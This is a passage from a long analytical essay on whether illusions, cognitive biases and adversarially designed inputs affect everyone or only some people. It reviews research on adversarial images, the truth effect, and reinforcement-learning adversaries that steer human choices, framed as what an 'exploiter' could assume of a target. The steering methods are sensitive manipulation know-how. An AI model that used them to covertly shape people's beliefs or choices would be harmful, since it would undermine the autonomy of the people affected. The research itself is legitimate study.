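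Other facts about a person do not seem to help much more. In the experiment by Makowski and colleagues, agreeable people were somewhat more susceptible, and antagonistic or disinhibited people somewhat less. The statistical evidence for these links is strong, but in a sample this size, a correlation of around 0.2 would be enough to produce it. Training may matter in some tasks. *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* reports that when the lines in Müller-Lyer figures differed greatly in length, visual experts judged them correctly 96% of the time and other people 87%. When the lines differed only slightly, the experts had no advantage.

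### Culture and the Müller-Lyer illusion

Where someone grew up might also predict what they see. Marshall Segall and colleagues reported in the 1960s that some peoples hardly see the Müller-Lyer illusion. They had tested nearly 2,000 people from 16 societies and found a stronger effect in those they classed as European. They suggested that people learn the illusion from carpentry, because the fins at the ends of the lines resemble the corners of rooms and buildings. On this view, someone raised among round huts would not learn to misread the fins.

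Amir and Firestone base their case against a cultural origin on several kinds of experiment:

- Researchers raised guppies in a tank with gravel and plants and trained them to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When the lines were equal, the fish chose the one with open fins.
- In photographs of natural scenery with measured distances, lines with open fins tended to come from physically longer things. Photographs that included buildings showed the same tendency, and no more strongly.
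- The illusion survives when curves or dots replace the straight lines and sharp angles.
- Blindfolded people who traced raised versions with a finger needed one line to be about 30% longer before the two felt equal. The figure for people looking at the lines was 28%.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that carpentry creates the illusion. They are weaker evidence against the milder claim that surroundings strengthen or weaken a bias everyone has, although the comparison of natural and built scenes also counts against this claim.

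More recent work has tested other figures. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* concerns the Coffer illusion, a pattern that people can see as rectangles or as circles. Among participants in the United States and Britain, 97% saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of Himba participants from traditional villages in Namibia saw only circles or saw them first. blue News (2025) reports that 81% of the American and British viewers saw only rectangles and 48% of the villagers saw only circles. *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, a conference abstract written partly in reply to Amir and Firestone, reports further differences among rural villagers, residents of a Namibian town, and British and American participants, including differences in how they perceive lines in the Café wall illusion.

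The Coffer result does not contradict Amir and Firestone's case about the Müller-Lyer figure. The pattern contains both shapes, so neither group is mistaken, and the groups differ in which shape they notice first. The cause of this difference is also unclear, since villagers and city dwellers differ in schooling and familiarity with tests as well as in architecture. Literacy alone probably does not explain it, because a large study described in PsyPost's *carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* found no effect of literacy on a range of illusions. Not every illusion varies between cultures. According to *When stripes in clothes deceive*, a dress with horizontal stripes looked thinner than a plain one to participants in both cultures tested.

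Going by the Coffer figures, a designer who had tested only Americans would wrongly predict what nearly every Himba villager sees first. Tests on other villagers would correct the error, so a profile can predict this difference.

### Images altered to mislead a computer

Computer vision gave researchers a way to look for shared weaknesses without testing people. A network that classifies images assigns a probability to each possible label. Someone with access to the network's internal settings can calculate which small change to each pixel would make a wrong label more probable, apply the changes, and repeat. The resulting image is called an *adversarial example*. A photo of a cat altered this way may still look like a cat to a person while the network classifies it as a dog.

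Nobody can do this calculation on a brain. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, relied on transfer instead. Earlier research had found that an image that fools five networks is more likely to fool a sixth, so they altered each picture to mislead ten networks at once. They also gave some of those networks a filter that blurred the picture towards its edges, as human vision does, to discourage alterations that people could not see. The altered pictures misled two other networks, not used in the design, between 57% and 89% of the time.

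Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by a flickering pattern that cut short further processing. They had to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog or spider and snake. The alterations changed brightness by up to 32 steps on a scale of 255, which was enough to notice, but people with unlimited time could generally still tell what the picture showed. For comparison, Elsayed and colleagues also added the same alterations upside down, which degrades the picture about equally but hardly affects the networks.

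Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on pictures with the upside-down alteration. Across all three pairs of labels, the intended alteration reduced accuracy more than the upside-down one in 61 of 91 cases (one person sorting one pair), compared with about 45 expected by chance. The average effect therefore looks real but modest. It is unclear from these counts whether the remaining people resisted the alterations or had a lucky session.

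In another part of the experiment, people had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to call it either a cat or a dog. People chose the intended label more than half the time for all three pairs of labels, and the bias was clearest when they answered quickly. Although poor image quality can explain extra mistakes, it cannot explain why those mistakes favour a label chosen in advance.

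Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) found that such alterations also bias people's choices slightly when they can look for as long as they like. According to Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that alterations made with standard networks failed to affect human perception, while small alterations made with networks trained to resist adversarial examples significantly disrupted it. The two studies may be compatible, since a bias can be too slight to change what people call a picture. It also makes sense that alterations made with resistant networks affect people more, because misleading a network that ignores meaningless changes to pixels requires making the picture look more like something else.

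Elsayed and colleagues made their pictures with only photographs and their labels as human input, so an open-loop adversary could use such pictures on someone it had never observed.

### Shared features or shared faults

One explanation for why a change calculated on a machine would affect people is that anything good at recognising objects has to rely on much the same evidence. An alteration that misleads many networks would then contain some real features of the wrong object. Elsayed and colleagues point to a picture of a cat that other researchers had altered to make a network label it a computer, even after rotation and similar changes. Parts of the altered picture look like a computer to people too. In an informal check on one cat picture, Elsayed and colleagues found that their own alterations looked less like a dog when they used fewer networks to make them.

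If this explanation is right, a search across many networks favours weaknesses they share and discards those found in only one. Such a search is well suited to finding universal exploits, but not faults specific to one brain. It would also miss photosensitive seizures, because few people have them and image classifiers don't have them at all.

This argument would be stronger if the networks had been more varied. All ten were convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, and they had learned from the same collection of photographs. They could share faults for that reason alone. But people did not learn to see from that collection, so faults that come only from the training data would not readily explain why the pictures affect people too.

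An experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that equally accurate classifiers can differ in how well their images influence human perception. They used five kinds of classifier to make ambiguous handwritten digits, then measured how often people saw the digit each classifier had steered the image towards. The rate was close to 60% for two convolutional networks, about 30% for two other designs and 20% for a simple statistical model. The statistical model was the least accurate on ordinary digits, at 93%, but the other four all scored between 97% and 99%. Accuracy therefore cannot explain why the convolutional networks influenced people about twice as often as the other two designs. People probably share more features with some kinds of network than with others.

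A search of this kind can also miss weaknesses that most people share. Human vision relies heavily on feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones, but the networks that Elsayed and colleagues used had none. People did better with more time, which might mean that feedback protects them. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people with unlimited time may instead be just as vulnerable to other pictures, which can't be found using these networks.

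### Images fitted to one viewer

Wei and colleagues used their digits to study differences between people. They steered a generator of realistic handwritten digits towards images that one classifier scored as equally likely to be either of two digits, or that two classifiers labelled differently. They kept out meaningless shapes with a model trained on other people's judgments of whether an image was a digit at all.

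They then asked 400 people to name about 500 images each. After excluding 154 who failed too many easy checks, they had 116,715 answers from the other 246, or about six for each of 19,943 images. People disagreed about more than half of the images.

The next step was to predict these answers, starting with a network trained only on ordinary digits. Training it further on everyone's answers raised its accuracy on the ambiguous images by about 20 percentage points. Training a separate copy on each person's own answers added about 5 more points for that person, and accuracy improved for 241 of the 246 people. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from data about people in general. The gains were smaller for photographs of animals and other objects in nine categories, at about 4 points from the group's answers and 2 from the individual's.

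Some of the 5 points may not be unique to the individual. Wei and colleagues sorted participants into eight clusters and found that a network fitted to one person predicted others in the same cluster better than people outside it. If those clusters are real types, an exploiter could learn a type from other people and would then need only a few of the target's answers to place the target in it. But the evidence is weak because the researchers formed the clusters by how well the networks predicted each other's participants, which partly guarantees the result.

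Wei and colleagues ran a further test with 18 people in a laboratory to see whether they could change someone's answer, which is harder than predicting it. Each person first named 500 ambiguous digits, and the researchers fitted a network to their answers. The researchers then formed 18 pairs and made about 180 new images for each pair, designed so that one person would read, say, a 3 and the other a 5.

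The new images made the two people split between the intended digits about 3 percentage points more often than the generic images did. When a split occurred, the share that went in the planned direction rose by about 12 points. Images made without reference to either person should split them in the planned direction about half the time, so the gain would bring the share to roughly 62%.

The study compared the fitted images with generic ones, not with images from a network fitted to the whole group. This makes the 3-point rise hard to interpret, because a better model of people in general might also have produced more splits. The 12-point rise is more informative because a group model makes the same prediction for both viewers and so can't indicate which of them will answer 3. To get the direction right more often than chance, the researchers needed information that distinguished the two viewers,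 which they had learned from the viewers' own answers.

This is direct evidence that interaction data can reveal how to steer one person differently from another, but the steering was weak and the conditions were favourable. Participants willingly answered 500 similar questions with nothing at stake. The individual networks also improved most on images that people in general found hard to read. A slight personal bias can decide how someone reads a shape halfway between a 3 and a 5, but it would rarely make them misread a clear 3. Because such a shape has no correct reading, the experiment changed what people reported without necessarily causing them to make mistakes.

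The procedure was also only partly adaptive. The researchers updated each person's network between the two rounds, then showed a fixed set of images regardless of new answers. Wei and colleagues propose choosing the images that would reveal the most about how a person differs from others, and feeding the answers back into the network. They expect this to reduce the number of trials needed, which would matter a good deal to anyone trying to learn about a person unwilling to complete 500.

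## Experiments on judgment: does everybody show the bias?

Experiments on judgment usually collect far fewer answers from each person than the 500 in the study of ambiguous digits, and most report only an average. In the well-studied truth effect, repetition makes a statement seem truer. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The average effect was 0.37 standard deviations after a correction for inflated effects in small studies. Repetition therefore works on average, but someone who wanted to use it on a stranger would also need to know how many people it fails with and whether it makes anyone more sceptical.

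### Why a significant average is not enough

In a typical experiment, participants sort trivia statements by topic. After a break, they rate how true those statements and an equal number of new ones seem. A person's truth effect is their average rating of the repeated statements minus their average rating of the new ones. *The truth revisited* (Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder, 2020) puts the ratings from eight such data sets on a scale from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true).

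In one of these data sets, 267 people had an average effect of 0.20. That is more than nine standard errors above zero, so chance cannot explain it. But the individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.34, and if they followed a bell curve, about 28% would fall below zero.

Noise accounts for some of those negative scores. Each person rated only about ten statements of each kind, and one person's ratings typically vary by about 0.5 from statement to statement, which adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.22 to each score. Removing this noise leaves true effects with a standard deviation of about 0.26. If these effects follow a bell curve, about 22% of people really find repeated statements less believable.

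But as in the advertising example, the same mean and spread would also fit a population in which repeating a claim backfires with nobody, rather than with one person in five. For example, 38% of people could shift by 0.53 while everyone else ignored repetition.

Researchers often do not discuss whether participants who show the opposite of the usual effect are truly different or just had noisy results. *When Average is Over*, a commentary on experiments with few participants and many trials, cites two papers in which 4 of 25 and 3 of 24 participants showed the opposite effect. Neither paper addressed this question.

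### Four models of who shows an effect

Julia Haaf and Jeffrey Rouder developed a way to test such possibilities against each other. They write each one as a statistical model of people's true effects, counting the expected direction as positive.

| Model | True effects | What an exploiter could assume of a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Zero in everyone | The exploit does nothing |
| Common effect | The same in everyone | Both direction and size |
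| Positive effects | Different sizes, none below zero | Direction, but only a typical size |
| Unrestricted | A bell curve that can include either sign | Neither, without knowing how many people reverse |

Each model assigns probabilities to possible results before anyone collects data. A *Bayes factor* compares two models by how probable each made the observed results. Haaf and Rouder (2018), in *Some do and some don't?*, give the example of two participants whom a distraction slows by 40 and 60 milliseconds. The common-effect model predicts two similar positive numbers, so it makes this result three times as probable as the unrestricted model does, for a Bayes factor of 3 to 1. The unrestricted model does worse because it also assigns probability to many results that did not occur, such as one person slowing down and the other speeding up.

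The positive and unrestricted models can look alike for one person but differ greatly for a group. In an example from Rouder and Haaf, true effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 30 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 40. Each person then has a 77% chance of a positive effect, but the chance that 100 people all have one is less than one in 100 billion, whereas the positive model makes that outcome certain. Nobody knows the mean and spread in advance, so the researchers simulate many plausible values and count how often everyone's true effect is positive, first without the data and then with them. If the data make that outcome more common, they support the positive model.

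The comparison can show that somebody in a group reverses without showing who. Its result also depends on how large the researchers expected the effects to be, so they usually repeat it with several reasonable expectations.

### Tasks in which nobody seems to reverse

The method gives its clearest results for tasks where people must ignore distracting information. In the Stroop task, the word "red" might appear in blue ink. In the flanker task, people respond to a letter in the middle of a row and are slower when its neighbours call for a different response. In the Simon task, the position of a stimulus conflicts with its meaning, as when the word "LEFT" appears on the right of the screen. According to Schnuerch and colleagues, earlier work with these models found nobody who truly responds faster when the distraction conflicts with the answer.

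In a colour Stroop experiment that Haaf and Rouder analysed, conflicting words slowed 38 people by an average of 91 milliseconds, and only one person appeared to speed up. The data favoured the positive model over the unrestricted one by 8 to 1. They also favoured it by 23 to 1 over a fifth model, in which some people have a positive effect and the rest have none. In the Stroop data from 121 people mentioned earlier, Rouder and Haaf found odds of about 6 to 1 against reversals, which fell to about 5 to 1 when they assumed larger effects in advance.

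These odds are moderate. Rouder and Haaf also think it likely that all 264 people in a third data set had a positive effect. But even if none of the 423 people in the three data sets truly has a reversed effect, the samples could have missed exceptions who make up as much as about 0.7% of the population.

A weaker version of the task gave a different result. Thirty-eight people saw the word "LEFT" or "RIGHT" on one side of the screen and had to report which side it was on. They were only 12 milliseconds slower on average when the word conflicted with its position, and ten people appeared to speed up. The data slightly favoured a model in which some people are unaffected over one in which everyone is affected equally, by 3.5 to 1. People could answer without looking directly at the word, so those who seemed immune may not have read it. When the experimenters later mixed in trials on which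 the word "STOP" told people not to respond, the average effect became much larger. If inattention explains the apparent immunity, anyone who could make these people read the word would remove that immunity.

A simple task can also produce true reversals. In an experiment described by Rouder and Haaf, 58 people judged whether a striped pattern tilted left or right. On average, they were 85 milliseconds faster with slight rightward tilts than with slight leftward ones, a highly significant difference. Yet the data favored the unrestricted model over the positive one by about 1,700 to 1. Six people were more likely than not to have the opposite bias, although the evidence reached 10 to 1 for only one of them.

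### What a reversal means

Rouder and Haaf call such reversals "qualitative" differences and suggest that they may need a different explanation from the usual effect. Schubert and colleagues object that an effect below zero is still a quantity on the same scale. If most villages were warmer in February than in January and a few were colder, they argue, nobody would conclude that different laws of physics applied in the villages that got colder.

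von Bastian (2021), in *Are there Reliable Qualitative Individual Differences in Cognition?*, answers the question in that title with "Probably Not". On this view, researchers who find a reversal should look for an ordinary difference of degree that explains it. Rouder and Haaf share that aim. They give the example of people who recognise faces of their own race better than other faces. For any given set of faces, the advantage goes one way for some viewers and the other way for others, but everyone may be following the same rule.

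The dispute matters to an exploiter because such a rule would make the direction predictable. An exploiter who knew the viewer's race could study other people to work out which faces the viewer would confuse. If no such rule exists, or nobody has found it, the exploiter has to test the viewer.

The direction of an effect can also depend on the situation. Haaf and Rouder describe an earlier experiment that reversed the usual flanker effect by replacing clear letters with shapes halfway between two letters. Schnuerch and colleagues describe experiments in which hard-to-read statements were more often true, and participants came to rate repeated statements, which are easier to process, as less true than new ones. A reversal in one person may therefore reflect what they have learned from their surroundings rather than a fixed trait.

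### The rise and fall of a reversed minority

Schnuerch and colleagues applied the four models to 38,904 truth judgments by 1,105 people. In five of their eight data sets, the unrestricted model beat the positive one by about 1,000 to 1. They concluded that most people believe repeated statements more but that a minority reliably believes them less. Two of the other data sets favoured a common effect, and the result for the last was unclear.

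Schnuerch and colleagues could not estimate the size of the minority with much confidence. Their unrestricted model gave a figure of about 20% in each of the five data sets, close to the rough calculation above, but they warn that this figure depends partly on their prior assumptions. When they tried to classify individuals, requiring odds of at least 3 to 1, they classed 69% as believing repeated statements more and only 1.3% as believing them less. They could not classify the other 29%. In one data set they identified nobody who believed repeated statements less, even though the model comparison indicated that there was at least one such person.

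The four models also left out the possibility that some people have a positive effect and others have none. If a person's true effect is zero, an estimate of it is about as likely to fall below zero as above. With dozens of such people, the chance that every estimate comes out positive is tiny. The comparison would then favour the unrestricted model over the positive one, even if nobody's true effect was negative.

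*Assessing qualitative individual differences with Bayesian hierarchical latent-mixture models* (Schnuerch and Rouder, 2026) introduced a model with separate classes for positive, null and negative effects. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (Zajdler and Schnuerch, 2026) cites that work among the evidence that people show either a positive truth effect or none, with no true reversals. *The Truth Effect Depends on Need for Cognition* (Zajdler, Rouder and Schnuerch) found the same two classes in two data sets. Schnuerch and Rouder both worked on the 2020 analysis, so they are revising their own result. If the revision is right, repeating a claim to a stranger may have no effect but should not make them believe it less.

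### Finding out who is susceptible

Hedge's warning that differences between people may not last also applies to the truth effect, and studies of whether those differences last have had conflicting results. In *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025) had 166 people rate 20 repeated and 20 new statements in each of two sessions about a week apart. In both this experiment and a second one that measured the effect differently, people's scores in one session barely predicted their scores in the next. Calio and colleagues think their measures were probably too noisy to reveal any stable differences.

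De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2026), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, collected 108,600 judgments, 200 from each of 113 people in Belgium and 430 in Britain, over five sessions in 33 days. They found differences between people that persisted across sessions, and an earlier version of the paper described the effect as practically absent in some people. The larger number of judgments per person is a likely reason for the disagreement with Calio and colleagues, though the studies also differed in other ways.

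Zajdler and Schnuerch reanalysed 32 studies to see how easily researchers could measure a person's truth effect. In the median data set, true differences between people were 0.41 times as large as the noise in a single rating, compared with usually about 0.10 for tasks such as Stroop and flanker. By their formula, a fairly reliable score (0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect) would take about 36 ratings of each kind for the truth effect and 600 trials of each kind for a Stroop-like task. However, an exploiter has less reason to measure the Stroop effect in one person, because its direction seems to be the same in everyone.

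Differences between people in the truth effect also shrink with time. In one study, the standard deviation of people's underlying effects was 0.29 immediately after they first saw the statements, 0.16 a day later, 0.04 after a week and 0.02 after a month. This may be because, as Zajdler and Schnuerch explain, a small average leaves little room for people to differ if no one's effect can be negative. Someone who repeats a claim a week later can therefore mostly ignore who the reader is, but also has less influence over what the reader believes.

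The spread also depends on how people first encounter the statements. In an experiment by Zajdler, it was 0.29 among people who had first sorted the statements by topic and 0.02 among those who had first judged whether they were true. Other studies have found that the average effect disappears when people judge truth first. The same person can therefore appear susceptible or immune depending on the setting.

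There is little evidence that an exploiter could predict a person's susceptibility from a profile. Calio and colleagues review studies of personality and thinking style and find that most reported links with susceptibility did not recur. The largest project they discuss found no relation between susceptibility and cognitive ability. More recently, Zajdler and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were *more* likely to belong to the susceptible class, perhaps because they process statements more deeply when they first see them. Asking people about themselves may not help either. In one experiment in *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments*, participants' predictions of their own truth effect were not significantly related to the effect they later showed.

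### Risky choices and patience across countries

Many of the best-known biases come from research on choices about money. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed *prospect theory*, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. They tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose. In one of their original problems, 80% of people preferred a guaranteed 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred the gamble.

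Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave the original problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, with the amounts adapted to local currencies. The results replicated for 94% of the problems, though some effects were weaker than in 1979. Twelve of the 13 comparisons the theory depends on also replicated.

This is strong evidence that the typical choices are not peculiar to one country, but it does not show that everyone within a country makes them. If the same people had answered both of the 1979 problems above, between 20% and 28% of them would not have chosen both the safe gain and the risky loss. A single answer to each problem also does not show whether someone who chose the less common option has a stable preference for it or was nearly indifferent and might choose differently another day.

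In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) studied 13,629 people in 61 countries. They measured temporal discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer it takes to arrive, and looked for five inconsistencies in it, such as discounting gains more steeply than losses. The inconsistencies appeared at similar rates across the varied sample, and people with low incomes did not differ significantly from others. However, choices varied with economic inequality and people's wider financial circumstances. An exploiter could expect most strangers to be drawn to an immediate reward, but would need to know more about them to predict how much they would give up for it. Taking less money now is not always a mistake, since some people need it to pay this month's rent.

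### Whether one bias predicts another

As with illusions, researchers have asked whether people who are prone to one bias are prone to others. *We Are All Behavioural, More, or Less* (Stango and Zinman, 2023) measured 17 biases in a representative panel of American consumers. Most people had several, and those with one bias were somewhat more likely to have others. This association was stronger after correcting for measurement error. The results support a general tendency toward bias, but people differed considerably in which biases they had.

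*On the relative independence of thinking biases and cognitive ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reported that anchoring, framing effects and the sunk-cost effect, among others, were largely unrelated to cognitive ability. People with higher cognitive ability did better on some other problems, including ones where a believable conclusion made an invalid argument look valid. In many of the tests, each person saw only one version of a problem, so these tests compared the average bias of higher- and lower-ability groups and did not measure any individual's bias.

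Measurement is a problem throughout this research. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, counted about a dozen biases with reliable measures and concluded that the field was still at an early stage. Even tasks with hundreds of trials can fail to show whether two effects are related. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, estimated the correlation between a colour Stroop task and an arrow flanker task. The plausible values ran from −0.27 to 0.39, so a person's Stroop effect might predict their flanker effect weakly or not at all.

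A correlation between tasks can also come from differences in general speed. Von Bastian imagines one person who takes 1,000 milliseconds on easy trials and 1,500 on hard ones, and another who takes 500 and 750. The first person's slowdown is twice as large, but both take 50% longer on the hard trials. If people who are slow at one task are slow at others, their raw slowdowns will be correlated across tasks even if they are no more distractible than anyone else.

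### What an exploiter could assume of a stranger

Interference from a conflicting word or symbol is the safest effect for an exploiter to assume in an untested target. Its direction seems to be the same in nearly everyone, and the chance that the target would show the opposite effect is below about 1%. But the exploiter would gain little, because the delay is usually less than a tenth of a second.

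Repetition and the standard money problems are reasonable bets with a known chance of failure. If the 2020 analysis of the truth effect was right, repeating a claim soon after its first appearance could backfire with as many as one person in five. The later analyses suggest that it would have no effect on some people and backfire with no one. In the two gambling problems, an exploiter can expect at least a fifth of people to depart from the typical pattern. These failures matter more to someone with one target and one attempt than to someone addressing a crowd, for whom they only reduce the average effect.

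Predicting whether someone prefers slight leftward or rightward tilts requires testing that person, because the average gives the wrong direction for perhaps one person in ten and nobody has identified a trait that distinguishes those people. The link between small numbers and the left hand requires repeated tests of the same person, because its direction was so unstable in Hedge's data. Finding out how strongly repetition affects a particular person also requires a test, which would have to use the same kind of first encounter and the same delay as the intended exploit.

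## Experiments on choice: adversaries trained on some people and tested on others

The experiments on judgment tested biases that psychologists had already described, mostly in answers to separate questions. But many choices come in sequences, and the outcome of one affects the next. Someone who controls those outcomes can arrange them in a huge number of ways. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) describes a game in which people choose between two options 100 times, and each option carries a reward on exactly 25 trials. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards.

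Nobody could test more than a few of these on people, so Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a model of how people play, had a program practise steering the model, and then tried the program on new people. The model learned from population data, and the program received interaction data only when it played against a real person.

### Practising on a model of other people

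The researchers began with records of people playing each game with nobody trying to steer them. They trained a *recurrent neural network* on these records. This kind of network processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a short summary of what has happened so far. At each step, the network received the player's last choice, any reward it earned and what was now on the screen. It then updated its summary and gave a probability for each possible next choice.

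Next, they froze the network and trained a second program, the adversary, on it, because training on people would have taken far too long. The adversary controlled the rewards or the pictures, and the network responded as a simulated player. The adversary learned by *reinforcement learning*, which means that it tried different inputs, earned points when the simulated player did what the researchers wanted, and came to favour the inputs that earned points. For the two-option game, Dezfouli and colleagues tried 18 training settings, with up to 900,000 training steps each, and kept the adversary that steered the network best.

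Finally, each adversary was tested on new people. The closed-loop adversaries received the network's summary of what the person had done so far, updated after every choice, while the open-loop adversary received no information about the person.

| Game | Adversary | People whose play trained the network | New people tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-option choice | Closed-loop | 484 | 157 |
| Go/no-go | Open-loop | 770 | 139 |
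| Trust game | Closed-loop | 232 | 209 (profit-seeking adversary), 155 (fairness-seeking adversary) |

### Steering choices, mistakes and investments

In the two-option game, people picked the left or right square and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign 25 rewards to each. People chose the target on 70% of trials on average, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest.

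The adversary achieved this through timing. Players never found out whether the square they didn't choose held a reward, so a reward there didn't influence them. In simulations, the adversary often opened with a run of rewards on the target. Once the player had settled there, it used up the other square's rewards while the player wasn't choosing that square, and rewarded the target only now and then. Some simulated players tried the other square, got nothing and went straight back to the target. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other square just as they went back.

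The go/no-go game tests self-control. People press a key when they see a common picture, which appears on 90% of the 350 trials, and hold back when they see a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the pictures, and its only inputs were the trial number and the number of each kind of picture already shown. People made an average of 11.7 errors when the adversary chose the order and 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary placed more of the rare pictures late in the session, when people in the training data were more likely to press by mistake, but kept them spread out. A cluster at the end would probably have alerted people.

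Two extra errors in 350 trials is a small effect, though chance is very unlikely to explain it. Dezfouli and colleagues excluded everyone in either condition who made 32 or more errors. The result therefore applies to people who did the task reasonably well, and it would miss anyone whom the adversary caused to make that many errors.

In the trust game, a person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of them with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner chose how much to pay back. The training data came from people whose partner repaid at random. One adversary then played the partner to earn as much as possible, and another to leave both sides with equal totals.

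The profit-seeking adversary repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply later and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the random partner or the fairness-seeking adversary. But a random partner is easy to beat, and a simple rule of paying well for a few rounds and then stopping might also have beaten it. The fairness-seeking adversary left a smaller gap between the two players' earnings than either of the others, so the same method can also be used for a goal that many players would endorse.

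### What the adversary learned about each person

The network's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns a history into a prediction, stayed fixed throughout each session with a real person. Only its running summary changed. This summary had ten numbers in the two-option game and three in the trust game, according to the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues.

Such a summary can distinguish someone who keeps switching squares from someone who stays put, and the adversary can treat them differently. But the network learned what such players do next only from the 484 people in the training data. If a player reacted to losses in a way that none of those people did, the network would keep making the same mistake until the session ended. In the study of ambiguous handwritten digits, by contrast, researchers retrained a network on each viewer's own answers, so their method could pick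 up habits that the group did not share.

Much of what the summary tracks may not reflect differences in people's habits. Two people with identical habits will make different choices by chance, and the adversary will then give them different rewards. A closed-loop adversary can therefore respond to each person's choices while exploiting a weakness that nearly everyone has.

### What closing the loop is worth

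The study does not measure how much the adversary gains from seeing people's responses. Comparing the 70% in the two-option game with the two extra errors in the go/no-go game does not show this either, because the games also differ in what the adversary controls, how much it could change, and how the researchers measured success.

A better experiment would use one game and randomly assign people to three groups. The first group would face the best fixed schedule that an adversary could find by practising on the network. The second would face the closed-loop adversary. Each person in the third would receive a recorded sequence of rewards that the closed-loop adversary had assigned to somebody else. If the closed-loop adversary did better than the recordings, the difference would show how much it gained by responding to the person playing. A fourth group, for whom the network's weights also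 changed during play, would show whether learning a person's lasting habits helps further.

Dan and Loewenstein made part of this comparison in simulation. Their simulated player used *Q-learning*, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option and more often picks the option with the higher estimate. A common-sense schedule, with the target's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end, produced 55% target choices. The best fixed schedule they found produced 64%, which is 14 percentage points above an even split, and a closed-loop program added 6 more to reach 70%. Those 6 points probably came mainly from reacting to chance choices rather than from exploiting differences between players, because every simulated player used the same algorithm.

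They also announced a contest to find the schedules that worked best on people. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the entrants, reports that the organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people. The entrant's team reached roughly 64% with its best fixed schedule, which was not significantly different from the winning fixed schedule. The team won overall with a closed-loop entry that reached 69.8%.

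These figures are very close to the simulated ones, but the team's two entries differed in more than the loop. The winning entry rewarded choices of the target in a regular pattern, with gaps between rewards that grew as people kept choosing it, and temporarily broke the pattern when they switched away. The team had noticed that people who tested its fixed schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic, and guessed that a predictable pattern would be attractive in itself. A rule based on this guess did about as well as the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained, although the two faced different groups of people.

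### An exploit that fits a kind of learner

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary for the two-option game on a network that had learned to imitate Q-learning. They then ran each adversary against the network the other had been trained on. The figures below give the share of simulated choices that went to the target option. In the last column, the simulated player is the network trained on people.

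| Adversary built for | Against the model of Q-learning | Against the model of people |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Both adversaries lost most of their advantage over an even split when they faced the wrong kind of player. Dan and Loewenstein found the same with schedules they had designed for a different model of choice. These schedules achieved only 53% when fixed and 52% when closed-loop on the Q-learning player, worse than the cruder common-sense schedule.

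The adversary trained on people also worked on people who had not supplied its training data. People therefore seem to have enough in common for one set of tactics to work on many of them, even though those tactics largely fail against a simple algorithm. Swapping the adversaries for people and Q-learning doesn't show how much individuals differ, because two people may learn in much more similar ways than a person and Q-learning do. Researchers could test for individual differences by grouping players by how they play, training an adversary on each group and testing it on the others.

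### From the model to real people

The adversary for people did better against the network (76.4%) than against real people (70%), so its advantage over an even split shrank by about a quarter. Both adversaries in the trust game also did slightly worse with people than in simulation. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those who supplied the training data.

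They also discuss a more general problem, *extrapolation error*. Ordinary play includes few of the strange reward sequences that an adversary produces, so a network trained on it may predict people's responses to them poorly. Training the adversary can make this worse, because it is rewarded for any sequence that steers the network, including one that works only because the network's predictions about people are wrong. The same could happen with any stand-in for the target, such as a language-model twin.

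Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to limit the problem. For cases where an adversary fails, they also propose retraining the network on people's responses to that adversary, training a new adversary and repeating. They expect this to succeed often but did not try it. The extra data could come from anybody, so an exploiter could correct the network's errors about people in general without collecting data from the target, but errors about what is peculiar to the target would remain.

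### Which responses change, and in whom

The average of 70% does not show how many people the adversary influenced. A 2026 analysis by George, Iyer and colleagues, *Attractor Inversion*, bears on this question. They fitted recurrent networks with only four internal units to choices in the two-option and go/no-go games. Networks this small are easier to analyze. If such a network repeatedly receives the same event, such as an unrewarded choice of one option, its preference eventually settles at a fixed value. They compared these fixed values with and without an adversary.

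In the two-option game, only the responses to unrewarded choices changed significantly. For one option, the resting value rose from −0.24 to 1.11 in log-odds, equivalent to a rise in probability from 44% to 75%. This would fit the tactic of rewarding the target only now and then, which depends on people staying with the target when it goes unrewarded. In the go/no-go game, the resting value for the rare picture changed sign, and the one for the common picture split into several unstable values.

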